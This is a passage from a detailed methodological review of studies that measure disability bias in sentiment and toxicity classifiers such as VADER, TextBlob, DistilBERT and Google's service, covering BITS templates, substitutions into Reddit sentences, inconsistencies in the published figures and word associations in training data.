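ScoreDev uses only the last two columns. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, which gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00 for the four sentences and an average of 0.10. ScoreDev has no sign and does not involve the control sentence. It measures how much the scores differ between phrases, so a tool that lowered every score by 0.80 for both P and Q would get zero, the same as a tool that penalised neither.

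LabelDistance needs a cut-off, so suppose a score of at least 0.05 counts as positive. Sentences 1, 2 and 3 are positive without a phrase, and only 1 and 3 are positive with P. Of the three sentences that are positive in at least one version, two are positive in both, so the distance is 1 - 2/3, or 0.33. Phrase Q changes no labels, so its distance is 0, and the average is 0.17. Only one of the eight altered sentences changed its label, which is 12.5%. The average LabelDistance is higher because it ignores sentences that are negative in both versions.

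LabelDistance also counts changes in both directions, so it cannot show whether a phrase makes sentences more negative or more positive. It becomes erratic when few sentences get the label being measured. If a tool gives that label to only one sentence before the change and only a different one afterwards, the distance is 1, the maximum, even if both sentences' scores barely moved.

Venkit and colleagues describe ScoreSense as an average, but their printed formula is a sum. That formula would give -1.20 for phrase P, and its result would grow with the size of the corpus. A group of 375 sentences (a quarter of the 1,500) with an average difference of -0.25 would score about -94. The published group values for the sentiment tools all lie between -0.25 and 0.04, so they must be averages.

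Prabhakaran and colleagues also warn that a good model should sometimes respond to a change of name, as in "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". They recommend testing in a wide range of sentences. BITS has ten templates, all short and written by its creators.

### Opposite results from VADER and TextBlob

These are the 2023 ScoreSense values for the four sentiment tools.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Non-disabled terms | Ordinary adjectives |
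|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | -0.25 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| Google | -0.04 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| DistilBERT | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.06 | -0.05 |

VADER lowers the score for clinical terms and hardly reacts to everyday ones, while TextBlob does the reverse. Their word lists explain this difference better than opposing attitudes toward medical and everyday language would.

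All five clinical terms are nouns, and TextBlob's list consists mainly of adjectives. Each clinical term has a ScoreSense of exactly 0.000, as expected if none of them had an entry. The everyday terms are adjectives, and several, including "blind" and "autistic", have entries.

VADER's list has more nouns, and some clinical names contain nouns that are negative in general use. "Attention deficit disorder" has the lowest ScoreSense of any term, -0.569. People rated "deficit" and "disorder" separately and had good reason to mark them down, because both words also describe problems outside medicine. VADER adds the two values together. If each were -1.7, the value that fits VADER's results for "blind", the total would be -3.4 and a sentence with no other scored words would get -0.66. "Depression" (-0.473) and "hearing loss" (-0.239) also contain ordinary negative nouns. "Visual impairment" doesn't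 seem to contain any word on the list, and its ScoreSense is 0.012.

VADER's clinical average depends on which diagnoses have unpleasant words in their names. Replacing "attention deficit disorder" with a diagnosis whose name contains no words in VADER's lexicon would change the average from -0.25 to about -0.14.

The two groups also cover different conditions. The clinical group includes depression and attention deficit disorder, which have no counterpart among the everyday terms. The everyday group includes two phrases with "handicapped". Only three conditions appear in both groups, and they match only roughly because "hearing loss" and "visual impairment" cover milder cases than "deaf" and "blind". The table compares the terms for these three conditions, with the clinical term's ScoreSense first.

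| Tool | Autism / autistic | Hearing loss / deaf | Visual impairment / blind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.007 / 0.012 | -0.239 / 0.012 | 0.012 / -0.316 | -0.07 / -0.10 |
| TextBlob | 0.000 / -0.185 | 0.000 / -0.337 | 0.000 / -0.445 | 0.00 / -0.32 |
| Google | -0.008 / -0.017 | -0.068 / -0.018 | -0.001 / -0.017 | -0.03 / -0.02 |
| DistilBERT | -0.248 / -0.336 | -0.341 / -0.305 | -0.358 / -0.264 | -0.32 / -0.30 |

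When clinical and everyday terms for the same condition are compared, VADER no longer shows a general penalty for clinical language. It penalises "hearing loss" but not "deaf", and "blind" but not "visual impairment". TextBlob still scores the clinical nouns higher, and DistilBERT scores the two kinds of wording similarly. These three pairs are enough to show that the group averages can't establish whether medical or everyday language gets lower scores. Answering that question would require many more matched pairs.

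Google's results are the weakest evidence of bias. Its scores fell by 0.04 for clinical terms and 0.02 for everyday terms, but by 0.05 for the ordinary adjectives. Venkit and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for Google only with clinical terms. They concluded from this result that the service is biased, although adjectives such as "ordinary" and "tall" lowered scores slightly more on average.

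### DistilBERT and the parents of a child

DistilBERT produced the most striking result in BITS, on the template "They are parents of a ___ child". In 2021, the sentence averaged -0.92 with clinical terms for disability and -0.94 with everyday ones, compared with 0.95 with terms for non-disabled people and 0.98 with ordinary adjectives. Although the template expresses no feeling, changing the group term moved the average from nearly the top of the scale to nearly the bottom.

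This gap is large partly because the model has no neutral class. Each average covers five sentences, one for each term, and DistilBERT tends to score each sentence close to +1 or -1. For "There was a ___ person at school", non-disabled terms and ordinary adjectives (sentences about, say, an ordinary or a tall person) both averaged 0.20, which is what three scores near +1 and two near -1 would produce. So DistilBERT apparently rated two of the five sentences in each group as strongly negative. It rated all ten sentences with a disability term as strongly negative, with averages of -0.995 and -0.997.

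The model clearly treats the groups differently. But the averages reflect how many sentences it labelled positive or negative more than how strong the sentiment was, and they vary a good deal between templates. "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden" scored 0.87 with everyday terms, not far below the 0.997 for ordinary adjectives. With clinical terms it averaged -0.02, so the model must have labelled some of those five sentences positive and others negative.

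The gap between clinical terms and ordinary adjectives shrinks when the sentence contains an emotion word. In the neutral templates, clinical terms averaged -0.70 and ordinary adjectives 0.76, a difference of 1.45. In the five templates with emotion words, the averages were -0.45 and -0.21, a difference of 0.24. A word such as "disgusting" can determine the label by itself, so the group term has little effect.

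Half of the templates are neutral, but only about one sentence in fifteen is, because each emotion template produces many sentences per term. An average over the whole corpus therefore mostly reflects sentences with emotion words such as "enraged" and "nauseating". It is better to look at the neutral templates separately to see how DistilBERT handles a plain mention of disability.

The ScoreSense values that Venkit and colleagues report for DistilBERT, -0.13 for the clinical group and -0.15 for the everyday group, are probably wrong. The 2023 scores for individual terms average -0.33 for the clinical group and -0.25 for the everyday group. The 2021 template scores agree with these averages. Weighted by the number of sentences, they put clinical terms about 0.3 below the ordinary adjectives and everyday terms a little over 0.2 below. The method of averaging can't be the reason for the discrepancy,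 because averaging the individual terms reproduces the group values exactly for VADER and to within 0.01 for TextBlob. The true effect for DistilBERT is probably about twice as large as reported, and the reported values also reverse the order of the two groups.

DistilBERT's ScoreDev of 0.89 is also suspect. For scores between -1 and +1, the maximum is 1.00, which requires half the terms to score +1 and half to score -1. To get 0.89, nearly every sentence would have to swing between the extremes as the term changed, even the ones about disgusting dinners. In 2021, the standard deviation of all DistilBERT's scores within a group, across every template and emotion, was between 0.86 and 0.96. The 2023 figure looks like that kind of overall spread rather than an average of the spreads for each sentence.

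### The toxicity models

Venkit and colleagues also tested two toxicity models from Detoxify, a free library by the company Unitary. One was trained on Wikipedia comments, and the other on a dataset that Jigsaw released for a competition on reducing unintended bias against groups of people.

Clinical terms raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.01 in both models. Everyday terms such as "deaf" and "autistic" raised it by an average of 0.06 in the first model and 0.10 in the second, even though only the second model's makers had tried to reduce bias.

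Half of that 0.10 comes from "mentally handicapped", which raised the second model's score by 0.253. "Autistic" raised it by 0.115, "deaf" and "physically handicapped" by 0.067 each, and "blind" not at all. Without "mentally handicapped", the average for the everyday group falls to 0.06. Since many people find that phrase offensive, a somewhat higher toxicity score for it is defensible in a way that one for "deaf" is not. The toxicity and sentiment scores have little in common. "Blind", which made no difference to the toxicity score, has TextBlob's lowest sentiment score of the ten terms.

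The LabelDistance values for these models are very high, at 0.92 and 0.93 for the first and 0.82 for both groups in the second. This is probably because very few of the control sentences count as toxic, so a few changes push the distance towards 1. The values don't mean that more than 80% of sentences became toxic. For clinical terms, the scores moved by only 0.01 on average.

### Nouns that do not fit the slot

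Clinical terms need a different sentence because "I have a visual impairment friend" is ungrammatical. The 2021 paper gives the example "They were alarmed because of the neighbour with Visual Impairment". The everyday term would go before the noun, as in "the blind neighbour". The two sentences differ in word order and in the word "with", as well as in the term, so they are not a minimal pair.

This hardly matters for VADER and TextBlob, since "with" has no sentiment value and most differences in word order don't affect either tool's scores. It might matter for DistilBERT and Google's model. A neural model could react to "with" followed by a diagnosis because that pattern is common in medical writing, or because the sentence ends on the diagnosis instead of on "neighbour".

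BITS cannot separate these effects, because none of the comparison terms uses the same construction. All ten non-disabled terms and ordinary adjectives go before the noun, and the 2023 control sentences leave the phrase out. A probe could compare "the neighbour with visual impairment" with "the neighbour with red hair" or "the neighbour with two sons", and "the blind neighbour" with "the red-haired neighbour". If DistilBERT also gave lower scores to sentences about "the neighbour with red hair", the construction would be part of the cause.

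The emotion slot has a similar problem. "They conversed about the deaf child, which enraged them" works, but "which gloomy them" and "which happy them" do not. "The dinner with my blind sibling was disapproving" is grammatical but makes little sense. The researchers edited the sentences by hand, so the final corpus may not include the worst of these, and its words can differ from those in the published lists. Any repair to a template has to be made in every version of the sentence, or the score difference will include the effect of the repair.

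The non-disabled terms are grammatical but rare. Hardly anyone describes a friend as "visually enabled", and "enabled" usually refers to software or equipment. Both word-list tools gave this group scores of about zero, but that may only be because the words aren't in their lists.

A template meant to be neutral can also contain a word with a sentiment score. VADER gives "friend" a positive value, so "I have a ___ friend" scores 0.49 with non-disabled terms, while the other four neutral templates score 0.00.

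### Figures that do not match the method

More seriously, the 2023 paper lists the 0.49 for "friend" under the wrong template. In 2021, "I have a ___ friend" was T2 and the sentence about a person at school was T3. The 2023 paper swaps the two, but the table of scores in its appendix still shows 0.49 for T2 and 0.00 for T3. As printed, VADER scores the sentence about a person at school as positive and the one about a friend as neutral, which its word list rules out. The rest of the table also matches the 2021 table to the last digit, so Venkit and colleagues evidently reprinted the old scores under the new template numbers.

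The list of ordinary adjectives changed completely, so it provides a second check. If the test included "good" and "great", that group's scores should be clearly positive. VADER's formula turns "good" (1.9) into 0.44 and "great" (3.1) into 0.62. Even if the other three adjectives have no effect, the five should average 0.21 in a neutral template, but the table has 0.03.

TextBlob fails the same check. The group's average in the neutral templates is -0.05, so the five adjectives must add up to about -0.25. In Debian's copy of the word list, "big" scores 0.0 and the five senses of "high" average 0.16, so "good", "new" and "great" would have to add up to -0.41, which is implausible. The 2021 list fits the average better, because Venkit and Wilson noted at the time that "ordinary" lowered TextBlob's score. If "ordinary" scored -0.25 and the other four adjectives scored zero, the average would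 be exactly -0.05.

The new 2023 results seem to use the old adjectives too. The adjective group's ScoreSense is 0.04 for VADER and -0.04 for TextBlob, and neither is plausible for a set that includes "good" and "great". The old adjectives, such as "tall" and "stout", make a fairer comparison than compliments do. But anyone who builds the test from the 2023 paper's list will find a wider gap between disability terms and ordinary adjectives than the paper reports, and could wrongly conclude that the tools have become more biased.

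One clinical term probably also differs from the list. The researchers list "autism spectrum disorder", but their scores for individual terms include "autism", with a ScoreSense of 0.007 in VADER. If "disorder" helps lower the score of "attention deficit disorder", "autism spectrum disorder" would have scored well below zero.

VADER's scores for the everyday terms are harder to reconcile. According to the 2023 scores, "blind" is the only one of the five terms that lowers VADER's score. It should score about -0.40 in a neutral template, and with the other four at zero the average should be -0.08, but the template table gives -0.18. The 2021 paper lists "deaf" alongside "blind" among VADER's most negative terms, and a score of about -0.50 for "deaf" would explain the difference. But in 2023, "deaf" had a ScoreSense of 0.012. The two runs may have used different copies of VADER's list, or one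 of them may contain a mistake.

The difference is large enough to affect the conclusion. The 2021 table puts everyday terms roughly 0.15 to 0.18 below non-disabled terms, about three times the -0.05 that Venkit and colleagues report for VADER in 2023. VADER would still penalise the clinical group more, but the contrast with TextBlob would be much weaker. (One entry in the table, for everyday terms in T10, is +0.18 where every neighbouring figure points to -0.18. It has probably lost its minus sign.)

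The LabelDistance results for VADER contain another contradiction. Venkit and colleagues give 17% for the clinical group and 47% for the everyday group in their text, but their table reverses these values. LabelDistance is an average over five terms, each of which can contribute at most 1. If "blind" is the only everyday term that changes VADER's labels, the everyday group cannot exceed 1/5, or 0.20, which rules out 0.47. Three of the clinical terms lower the score, so the limit for that group is 0.60 and 0.47 is possible. The table must therefore be right, provided that the 2023 scores for individual terms are correct.

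The text also describes the values as the percentage of sentences that changed from positive to negative, but LabelDistance is a different quantity, as the invented example showed. LabelDistance also depends on a cut-off, which the paper doesn't give.

The main findings hold despite these errors. TextBlob gives "blind" a value of -0.5, and DistilBERT rated "They are parents of a ___ child" as strongly negative with disability terms and strongly positive without them. But the BITS scores for individual terms or single templates are better to cite than the group summaries, and they are worth checking against the word list where there is one.

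### BITS and current tools

The published BITS results describe the tools as they were between 2021 and 2023. Venkit and Wilson's public repository for the corpus has 2,896 sentences, including test sentences for race and gender, but lists no results for later tools. Neither paper covers the large language models that many people now use to label sentiment, and the scores for DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

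Age matters less for the word-list tools. The 2023 paper cites the documentation for TextBlob 0.15, an older release than the one now documented, but a sentence will get the same score if the word list and averaging rule haven't changed. Google's scores may well have changed. DistilBERT's scores could be reproduced exactly if the original files are still available, but neither paper identifies the fine-tuned version used.

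Rerunning BITS would take little computing power, but deciding what to run is harder. The term lists, template numbers and sentence counts differ between the two papers, and the scores don't always match the lists printed beside them. A new study would have to start from the sentences in the repository and publish the score of each one.

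## Disability phrases substituted into real sentences

The BITS templates are short and plain, and few people write like that online. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) points out that text built from templates is often unnatural and looks quite different from the text a classifier has to handle. A tool could do well on templates and badly on real comments, or the other way round. Some researchers therefore take sentences that people have written and replace one word or phrase in each.

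Real sentences also vary more in tone than template sentences do, and tone affects how much a substitution changes the score. When Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns in online comments with famous names, toxicity scores changed less in comments that were already toxic (a correlation of -0.48 between the original score and the size of the change). A random sample of comments includes mild and strong ones in roughly the proportions that a tool processes in use.

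The disadvantage of using real sentences is that the researcher doesn't control the words around the substituted phrase. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs that should not get the same score, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult. Disability phrases can easily produce such pairs. If "a blind person" replaces "he" in "He couldn't see what was wrong", a remark about judgement becomes one about eyesight. Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments than among toxic ones, so they analysed the two kinds separately. They also tested template sentences in which every pair should score the same.

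### Fifty-six phrases in place of a pronoun

Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 random sentences containing "he" or "she" from a collection of Reddit comments. They replaced the pronoun with each disability phrase in turn and calculated the score differences. Prabhakaran and colleagues had used pronouns in the same way, partly because searching for particular names would have tied the sample to those names' cultures.

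The phrases are 56 English expressions for people with disabilities. Hutchinson and colleagues sorted them into 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended phrases, using guidelines from three US organisations: the Anti-Defamation League, the ADA National Network and SIGACCESS, a professional group for accessible computing. The published lists also include one phrase of each kind for people without disabilities, for a total of 58.

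| Category | Recommended | Non-recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | a deaf person, a person who is deaf | the deaf, a deaf mute person |
| Unspecified | a person with a disability | a disabled person, a differently abled person |
| Mobility | a wheelchair user, a person who walks with a limp | a wheelchair-bound person |
| Mental health | a person with depression | an emotionally disturbed person |
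| Cognitive | a person with dyslexia, a person with ADHD | a slow learner, a deranged person |
| Chronic illness | a person who is chronically ill | an invalid |
| No disability | a person without a disability | a normal person |

The two lists don't correspond to person-first and identity-first language. The recommended list includes "a deaf person" but not "a disabled person", although both are identity-first. The lists also don't always describe the same condition. "A deranged person" doesn't mean someone with dyslexia, so a difference between the cognitive phrases could come from the condition as much as from the wording.

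The researchers scored sentiment with Google's Cloud Natural Language service as it was in May 2019. The table gives the average score differences, with the pronoun as the control.

| Category | Recommended | Non-recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | -0.09 | -0.27 |
| Mental health | -0.03 | -0.15 |
| Hearing | -0.02 | -0.09 |
| Unspecified | -0.05 | -0.10 |
| Short stature | -0.01 | -0.03 |
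| Sight | -0.02 | -0.03 |
| Cognitive | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| Epilepsy | -0.03 | -0.03 |
| Physical | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| Cerebral palsy | -0.06 | -0.02 |
| Mobility | -0.11 | -0.03 |
| Down's syndrome | -0.14 | -0.01 |
| No disability | -0.05 | -0.02 |
| Average | -0.04 | -0.06 |

The average shifts are small. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' experiment with Reddit comments, swapping famous names within a single comment produced sentiment scores with a standard deviation of 0.072. A shift of 0.04 or 0.06 would be hard to notice in one sentence, but averaging over 1,000 sentences can reveal it.

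Results for individual categories vary much more and don't closely match the style guides' recommendations. The non-recommended phrases lowered the score more in six of the twelve disability categories, the recommended phrases lowered it more in four, and there was no difference in two. "An invalid" lowered the score the most, by 0.27. Some of that drop may come from the word's other meaning, as in "an invalid argument". "A person with Down's syndrome" lowered the score by 0.14, while an outdated slur for the same people lowered it by only 0.01. The model may have seen the slur too rarely to associate it with anything, but nobody outside Google can check this.

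Perspective's toxicity scores separated the two lists more clearly, rising by 0.007 on average for recommended phrases and 0.057 for non-recommended ones. The scores also rose far more for the slur (0.14) than for "a person with Down's syndrome" (0.02).

### The phrase "a person without a disability"

*Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, an earlier version of the study by Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, says that the two phrases for people without disabilities were included "to enable comparisons". Neither version discusses the comparison for these sentiment scores, though it considerably weakens the main result.

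"A person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05, about as much as the average recommended disability phrase (0.04). "A person with a disability" also lowered it by 0.05, so the two phrases, which are the closest to a minimal pair in the experiment, had the same effect to two decimal places.

Each published score difference combines two effects:

phrase - pronoun = (phrase - control phrase) + (control phrase - pronoun).

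The second part is the effect of replacing a pronoun with any longer description. If that effect is -0.05, the average recommended phrase itself has almost no effect (about +0.01).

The replacement alone is likely to have an effect. "She" refers to someone the reader already knows about, while "a person without a disability" introduces a stranger and mentions a seemingly irrelevant fact. In "She told me she had lost her keys", replacing the first "she" gives an odd sentence, and replacing the second gives a sentence about two people. Fryer and colleagues say that this study's method can produce incoherent or contradictory text when a sentence mentions several people or things. Some phrases are also plural, so "He was late" becomes "The deaf was late" unless someone corrects the verb.

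*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) found such an effect with a much milder change. Barriere and Cifuentes replaced the names of people in 8,891 English tweets with common names from various countries. With names from each of the 15 countries in their results, a widely used Twitter sentiment classifier labelled more tweets negative than before the replacement (by 3.4% to 7.9%) and fewer positive. This happened even with British and American names. They think the cause is that the altered tweets were slightly unlike real ones. They also measured how surprising each version of a tweet was to the underlying language model. The more surprising versions tended to score as less positive, though the correlation was weak (about -0.14). They tested a different classifier from Google's, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over, but replacing "he"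 with a phrase such as "a person with spinal curvature" is likely to be more surprising than changing a surname.

"A person without a disability" is not a clean control either, because it contains the word "disability". A model whose scores were affected by that word but not by "without" would also score the two phrases alike. "A normal person", at -0.02, avoids the word but contains "normal", which may have some sentiment of its own. The table shows how much of four results remains with each of these phrases as the control.

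| Phrase | Control: pronoun | Control: "a normal person" | Control: "a person without a disability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recommended phrase | -0.04 | -0.02 | +0.01 |
| a person who is chronically ill | -0.09 | -0.07 | -0.04 |
| a person with Down's syndrome | -0.14 | -0.12 | -0.09 |
| an invalid | -0.27 | -0.25 | -0.22 |

A longer phrase unrelated to disability, such as "a person with red hair", would have been a better control. Without one, the experiment can't show that Google's model scored recommended disability phrases lower than other descriptions of people.

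Comparisons between two disability phrases don't depend on the control, because the pronoun's score cancels out. "A person with Down's syndrome" scored 0.11 lower than "a person with epilepsy", which has the same grammar and nearly the same length. "An invalid" had the largest drop but is shorter than most of the other phrases, so length can't explain that result. The model's scores therefore depended on particular conditions and words, sometimes strongly.

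### Replacing "disability" in posts about disability

Venkit and colleagues avoided the pronoun problem by starting from sentences that already mentioned disability. They replaced the words "disability" and "disabled" with the twenty BITS terms and made control versions with no group term.

The material first appeared in a 2021 paper by Venkit and Wilson. They collected 238 posts and 1,782 comments from Reddit's disability forum, along with tweets that contained "disability" or "disabled". They kept 70 Reddit sentences and 141 tweets, all of them simple and none mentioning a very specific disability. Substituting terms into these produced 1,421 Reddit sentences and 2,780 tweets, or 4,201 in all. Since 211 originals with 20 terms each would give 4,220, nearly every original must appear about twenty times, so the evidence comes from 211 hand-picked sentences rather than 4,201 independent ones.

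The two papers give different collection dates and tweet counts for their sentences. The 2021 paper reports 53,454 tweets from one week in July 2021, and the 2023 paper reports 13,454 tweets from July 2021 to July 2022. The dates of the Reddit collection also differ by a year, yet both papers report 238 posts, 1,782 comments and the same final totals. Collections from different years are very unlikely to match like this, so the papers almost certainly describe the same sentences, and the second is not an independent replication of the first.

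These are the average sentiment scores from 2023. They are scores, not score differences.

| Group | VADER | Google | TextBlob | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms | -0.27 | -0.09 | 0.05 | -0.44 |
| Everyday terms | -0.13 | -0.04 | -0.18 | -0.41 |
| Non-disabled terms | 0.02 | -0.01 | 0.32 | -0.12 |
| Ordinary adjectives | 0.06 | -0.03 | 0.36 | -0.08 |

VADER's results resemble its BITS results, as expected of a tool that uses a word list. Google's differences are again small, and only the 0.08 difference between clinical and non-disabled terms is statistically significant. DistilBERT scored both kinds of disability term about 0.3 below the non-disabled terms, which is close to its BITS results for individual terms. This is the most informative result in the table, because a neural model could have behaved quite differently in real sentences.

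In BITS, none of the clinical terms changed TextBlob's score, and the non-disabled terms had an average effect of zero. Swapping one kind for the other in the same sentence should therefore make almost no difference. TextBlob's 2021 figures for Twitter fit this, averaging 0.02 for both groups. The 2023 averages of 0.05 and 0.32 can't be right, because TextBlob's word list can't produce that gap.

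The 2021 paper has a clearer error in its Reddit results. These are the sentiment scores it gives for Reddit.

| Group | VADER | TextBlob | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms | -0.31 | 0.15 | -0.31 |
| Everyday terms | -0.18 | 0.31 | -0.18 |
| Non-disabled terms | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary adjectives | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

All twelve numbers also appear in the paper's table of BITS results, where they are VADER's scores for the first three templates. For example, 0.49 is VADER's score for "I have a ___ friend" with non-disabled terms. Someone evidently copied the wrong rows, so the paper contains no usable sentiment averages for Reddit.

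The Twitter scores don't have this problem.

| Group | VADER | TextBlob | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms | -0.21 | 0.02 | -0.64 |
| Everyday terms | -0.10 | -0.10 | -0.62 |
| Non-disabled terms | 0.04 | 0.02 | -0.49 |
| Ordinary adjectives | 0.07 | -0.01 | -0.47 |

Venkit and Wilson set a strict significance threshold of 0.001. On the tweets, VADER's results were significant for both groups of disability terms, and TextBlob's were significant for the everyday terms. DistilBERT's p-values were 0.005 and 0.011, which are below the more usual threshold of 0.05 but above 0.001.

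Another difficulty is that the other words in a sentence about disability often depend on the one being replaced. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives a religious example, in which replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" in "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" puts a statue of Vishnu in a church. Similarly, "Disabled parking is always full" would become "Tall parking is always full" or, with a clinical term, "Depression parking is always full". Neither paper prints its altered sentences, so readers can't tell how many came out like this or how the researchers repaired them. Such odd sentences could affect DistilBERT and Google's model, but would have little effect on the two word-list tools.

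### Whether the models or the conversations are to blame

Venkit and colleagues used these results to ask whether low scores come from the way people talk about disability or from the tools. They report that the sentences scored as neutral when they contained non-disabled terms, ordinary adjectives or no group term. They infer that the bias comes mainly from associations the models learned in training rather than from the conversations.

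This is partly right. All versions of a sentence share the same surrounding text, so that text can't by itself explain why one version scores lower than another, even if every sentence is a complaint. For VADER, and with less certainty for DistilBERT, the difference comes from how the tool handles the substituted term.

The claim that the conversations are neutral is much weaker. The 2023 paper gives no average for the control sentences, and TextBlob's scores of 0.32 and 0.36 in its table are clearly positive, though unreliable. More importantly, in the 2021 results, DistilBERT gave tweets an average score of -0.49 with non-disabled terms and -0.64 with clinical terms, so about three-quarters of the negative score was there without any disability term.

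The 2023 average for the same group of terms is only -0.12. Two-thirds of the sentences are tweets, so if both figures are right, the Reddit sentences must have averaged about +0.60. The overall average would then be near zero because DistilBERT rated the tweets as negative and the Reddit sentences as positive, on average.

DistilBERT has no neutral class, so its scores don't prove that the tweets were gloomy. VADER and TextBlob gave the same tweets average scores of 0.04 and 0.02 when they contained non-disabled terms. The tweets are also a poor sample of conversation about disability. The researchers chose 141 simple sentences from many thousands of tweets, and people with a grievance may well write longer and messier ones. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), automatic sentiment analysis rated 53.06% of a set of Reddit posts by disabled people as negative overall. Some of those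 ratings may reflect a penalty on disability words, which a study of whole conversations would have to separate out.

The same method, with a different calculation, could show how much the disability phrase and the rest of a post each contribute to its score, at least as far as the tool rates the rest of the text correctly. This would mean reporting two estimates for each post. The score with a suitable control phrase in place of the disability phrase estimates how negative the rest of the text is, and the difference between that score and the score with the disability phrase estimates what the disability phrase adds.

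The second half of the inference, that the models learned the bias in training, doesn't apply to VADER and TextBlob, which use word lists. It is plausible for DistilBERT, but then the contrast between models and conversations no longer holds, because a model learns its associations from text that people wrote. Those associations could have come from negative discussion of disability in that text. Hutchinson and colleagues looked for such a pattern in online comments about mental illness.

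### Other controls and other ways to rewrite a sentence

Newer studies of related questions have better controls. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) examines how language models respond to people in distress. It adds a short sentence such as "I'm disabled." before a real post and leaves the post unchanged. Every post appears in 16 versions, including one with no added sentence and two that disclose only that the writer is a student or a teacher. Those two versions measure the effect of disclosing anything personal, which Hutchinson and colleagues' experiment could not isolate. The study also includes majority counterparts for some identities, such as "straight" for "gay", but not for "disabled", so student and teacher are the best comparisons available for that word.

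Another option is to compare identities with one another instead of with a neutral control. Wang and Song (2026) did this for hate speech in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026, they ran 421 templates through four current language models, naming a different group in each version: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template and group, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for that group. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women clearly more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For disabled people, none of the four models had a gap clearly different from zero.

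A sentiment study could subtract the average score of the other groups in the same way. This would largely cancel out the effect of the odd replacement on the score, provided every phrase fitted the sentence equally well. But the result would only show whether a tool scores disability lower than other identities. If the tool lowered the score for all seven groups by the same amount, every difference would be zero.

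Language models can also help when several words in a sentence must change together. Fryer and colleagues gave a language model real comments and instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, it changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim woman to a Jewish man, so the new version still made sense. Automatic filters removed poor rewrites, and human raters judged whether each remaining one was fluent, no longer referred to the original identity, deserved the same label and kept a similar meaning. *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses a language model to write new test sentences for sentiment tools, along with matching versions for another group.

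Neither method yields minimal pairs, because several words can change at once. In Fryer and colleagues' example, a difference in score could come from the religion, the garment or the change of "woman" to "man". A word-by-word substitution lets researchers attribute the difference to one phrase but may leave a sentence that nobody would write. A study could apply both kinds of rewrite to the same posts. If a disability phrase lowered the score by a similar amount in each, awkward wording would be an unlikely explanation.

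## Training text as a source of the difference, and attempts to remove it

The values in TextBlob and VADER come from human ratings of single words. A trained classifier learns its weights from labelled texts, so a word can get a negative weight just because it often appears in negative texts.

### How a word acquires a weight

The simplest trained classifiers count words. Suppose a set of film reviews is half positive and half negative, and "deaf" appears in 30 positive reviews and 70 negative ones. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence, gives "deaf" a weight of

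ln(30 / 70) = -0.85.

If no other word in "My neighbour is a deaf person" has a weight, the classifier gives the sentence a 0.30 probability of being positive, even though the 70 critics may all have been complaining about the script.

Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can do better. If the same 70 reviews contain words such as "dull", which predict the label more reliably, "deaf" may end up with a weight near zero. But with only a few examples of a word, no method can reliably separate its effect from the effects of the words around it.

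Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, documented a real case in 127,820 Wikipedia comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). Their neural network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Such a network can use context, but the training data had too few harmless examples for it to learn when the word did not indicate toxicity.

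### Words that accompany mental illness

Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a similar pattern around disability in 405,000 online comments released by Jigsaw. Human raters had labelled the comments for toxicity and mentions of four types of disability. Only mental illness came up often enough to study, since each of the other types had fewer than 100 comments. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 1,030 (21%) were labelled toxic, compared with about 8% of the whole dataset.

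A classifier trained on these comments could therefore learn to treat mentions of mental illness as a sign of toxicity. The gap does not necessarily reflect how people in general talk about mental illness. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which describes the dataset, notes that bias in toxicity models can come from who comments online, the raters' prejudices, or the choice of comments to label.

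Hutchinson and colleagues balanced the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments before examining which words accompany mentions of mental illness. Among comments that mentioned it, they repeated toxic ones at random until they had 3,859, the number of non-toxic ones. They then drew 3,859 toxic and 3,859 non-toxic comments that did not mention mental illness, for a total of 15,436. Without this balancing, common insults could have looked typical of comments mentioning mental illness merely because a larger share of those comments were toxic.

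The team then compared how often each word and two-word phrase occurred in the two halves, using a log-odds measure. Suppose each half contains 100,000 words, and "homeless" occurs 80 times in the half about mental illness and 20 times in the other. The odds of meeting the word are about four times as high in the first half, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by the standard error shows how far this is from chance:

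score = 1.39 / √(1/80 + 1/20) = 1.39 / 0.25 = 5.5.

With counts of 8 and 2, the ratio is still 4, but the score falls to 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. (The published method also corrects for rare words.) So a high score can mean a strong association, a common word or both. The published score of 12.2 for "homeless" does not mean the word was 12.2 times as frequent.

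Apart from names for the condition itself, such as "mentally ill", many of the highest-scoring words were about social problems or treatment. The table shows the top five of each.

| Social word | Score | Treatment word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
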